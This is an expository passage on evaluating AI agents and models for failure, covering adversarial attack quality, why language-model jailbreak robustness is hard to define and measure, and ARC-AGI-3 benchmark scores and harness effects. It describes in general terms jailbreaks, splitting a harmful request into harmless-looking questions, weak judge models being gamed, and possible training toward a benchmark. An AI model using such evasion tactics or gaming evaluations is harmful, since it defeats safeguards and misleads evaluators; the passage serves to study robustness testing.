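If an agent can be any program, no method can always determine whether it ever fails. For any program Q, we can build an agent that simulates Q one step per round, acting correctly until Q stops and wrongly as soon as it does. This agent fails if and only if Q stops. A program that could decide whether any given agent ever fails, even in one known environment, would therefore solve the halting problem. Legg's true but unprovable statements about predictors are a related limit. If only the first T rounds count and nothing is random, a tester can find out whether the agent fails in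 an environment by running it there for T rounds. Repeating this for every environment in a class may still take far too long.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Most networks are too large for exhaustive verification, so researchers attack them instead. An attack may fail because it was too weak, so RobustBench's figures are upper limits on robust accuracy.

How close such a limit is to the truth depends on the quality of the attacks. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from any attack, with 100 per cent meaning it matched the best throughout. On CIFAR-10, one widely used attack scored 90.9 per cent in one software library and 26 per cent in another. Such differences often come from details like how many times the attack restarts from a new point. A developer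 using the weaker version could report a much higher robust accuracy for the same network. Even a score of 100 per cent would mean only that no tested attack did better.

Researchers can check an attack on an image classifier by removing the limit on how much it may change the image. The attack could then replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so every classifier should fail. If the attack still doesn't succeed, something is wrong with it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that this check doesn't work for language models, because automated attacks at the time often failed even when the model was undefended and the prompt had no limit.

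### When failure is hard to define

It is easy to tell when a classifier has given the wrong label or a humanoid has fallen over, but harder to tell when a language model has failed. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that language models' robustness is harder to define, achieve and evaluate than that of image classifiers, and that research on it may go another decade without meaningful progress.

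Developers want models never to give harmful answers, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Even people find it hard to judge whether instructions for a bomb would work. The attacks also have no natural limit. An image attack may be limited to changing each pixel value by up to 8/255, but a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, can be any text. A prompt that merely asks the model to repeat a harmful sentence might count as a success, although it reveals no new weakness.

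Finding the worst prompt is difficult too. Pixel values can change gradually, so an attacker can calculate which small changes increase a classifier's error. Text can't be changed gradually in this way, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than automated methods do. Developers therefore tend to train models against attacks they already know.

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack has worked. Many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can get a nearly perfect score while letting through every harmful answer the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test.

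Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than classification errors, because a model should not explain how to build explosives in any context. They answer that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. A stronger reply is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of average attacks, but see hardly any progress in the worst case.

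If a model resists 999 prompts in 1,000, a careless attacker will usually fail, but someone who finds the remaining prompt can reuse it and share it. Improving a model's average resistance therefore protects much less against people who will search for a long time than against people who won't.

Schwinn and colleagues largely agree with the criticism and recommend testing one type of harm at a time on models that everyone can inspect. This would make results easier to compare, but a model that passes such a test could still be vulnerable to attacks the test leaves out.

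### Scores that rose within six months

Games make failure easier to measure. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the organisation ARC Prize, has 135 turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. When the test launched in March 2026, people with no preparation had solved every game, while the best AI model scored 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

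The score is not the share of games that an agent solves. For each level, it is

(human actions / agent actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1 per cent. One that solved every level with 26 per cent more actions than the person would get about 63 per cent.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember. The claim that the best models fail in these games was true of the models available in March, but it was out of date by September.

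The harness can matter as much as the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new harness. If an agent is a rule that maps histories to actions, changing a model's harness in this way produces a different agent.

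Success may be just as specific. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, with a harness built by hand for one known game, scored 97.1 per cent in that game but 0 per cent in an unfamiliar one. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles, but the results can't confirm this.

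### What one failure shows

A single failure refutes a guarantee that an agent succeeds in every environment in a class. The collision-avoidance network with one bad input lacks the property that Katz and colleagues tested, however rare that input is. But one failure does not show that the agent performs poorly across a broad class of environments.

A tester can measure how broad a weakness is by varying the failing environment and counting how often the agent still fails. Suppose TiZero shoots into its own goal from one arrangement of players. If it doesn't do so from any of 300 randomly chosen, slightly different arrangements, its failure rate among such arrangements is probably below 1 per cent. If it does so from 200 of them, the weakness is much broader. A weakness can matter even if the failing situations are rare in ordinary play, because an opponent may be able to create them.

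After retraining an agent, developers need new variations, because the agent may have learned to handle only the old ones. Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting positions from which their humanoids had fallen during training. One humanoid no longer fell from any of these positions, but it still fell from others.
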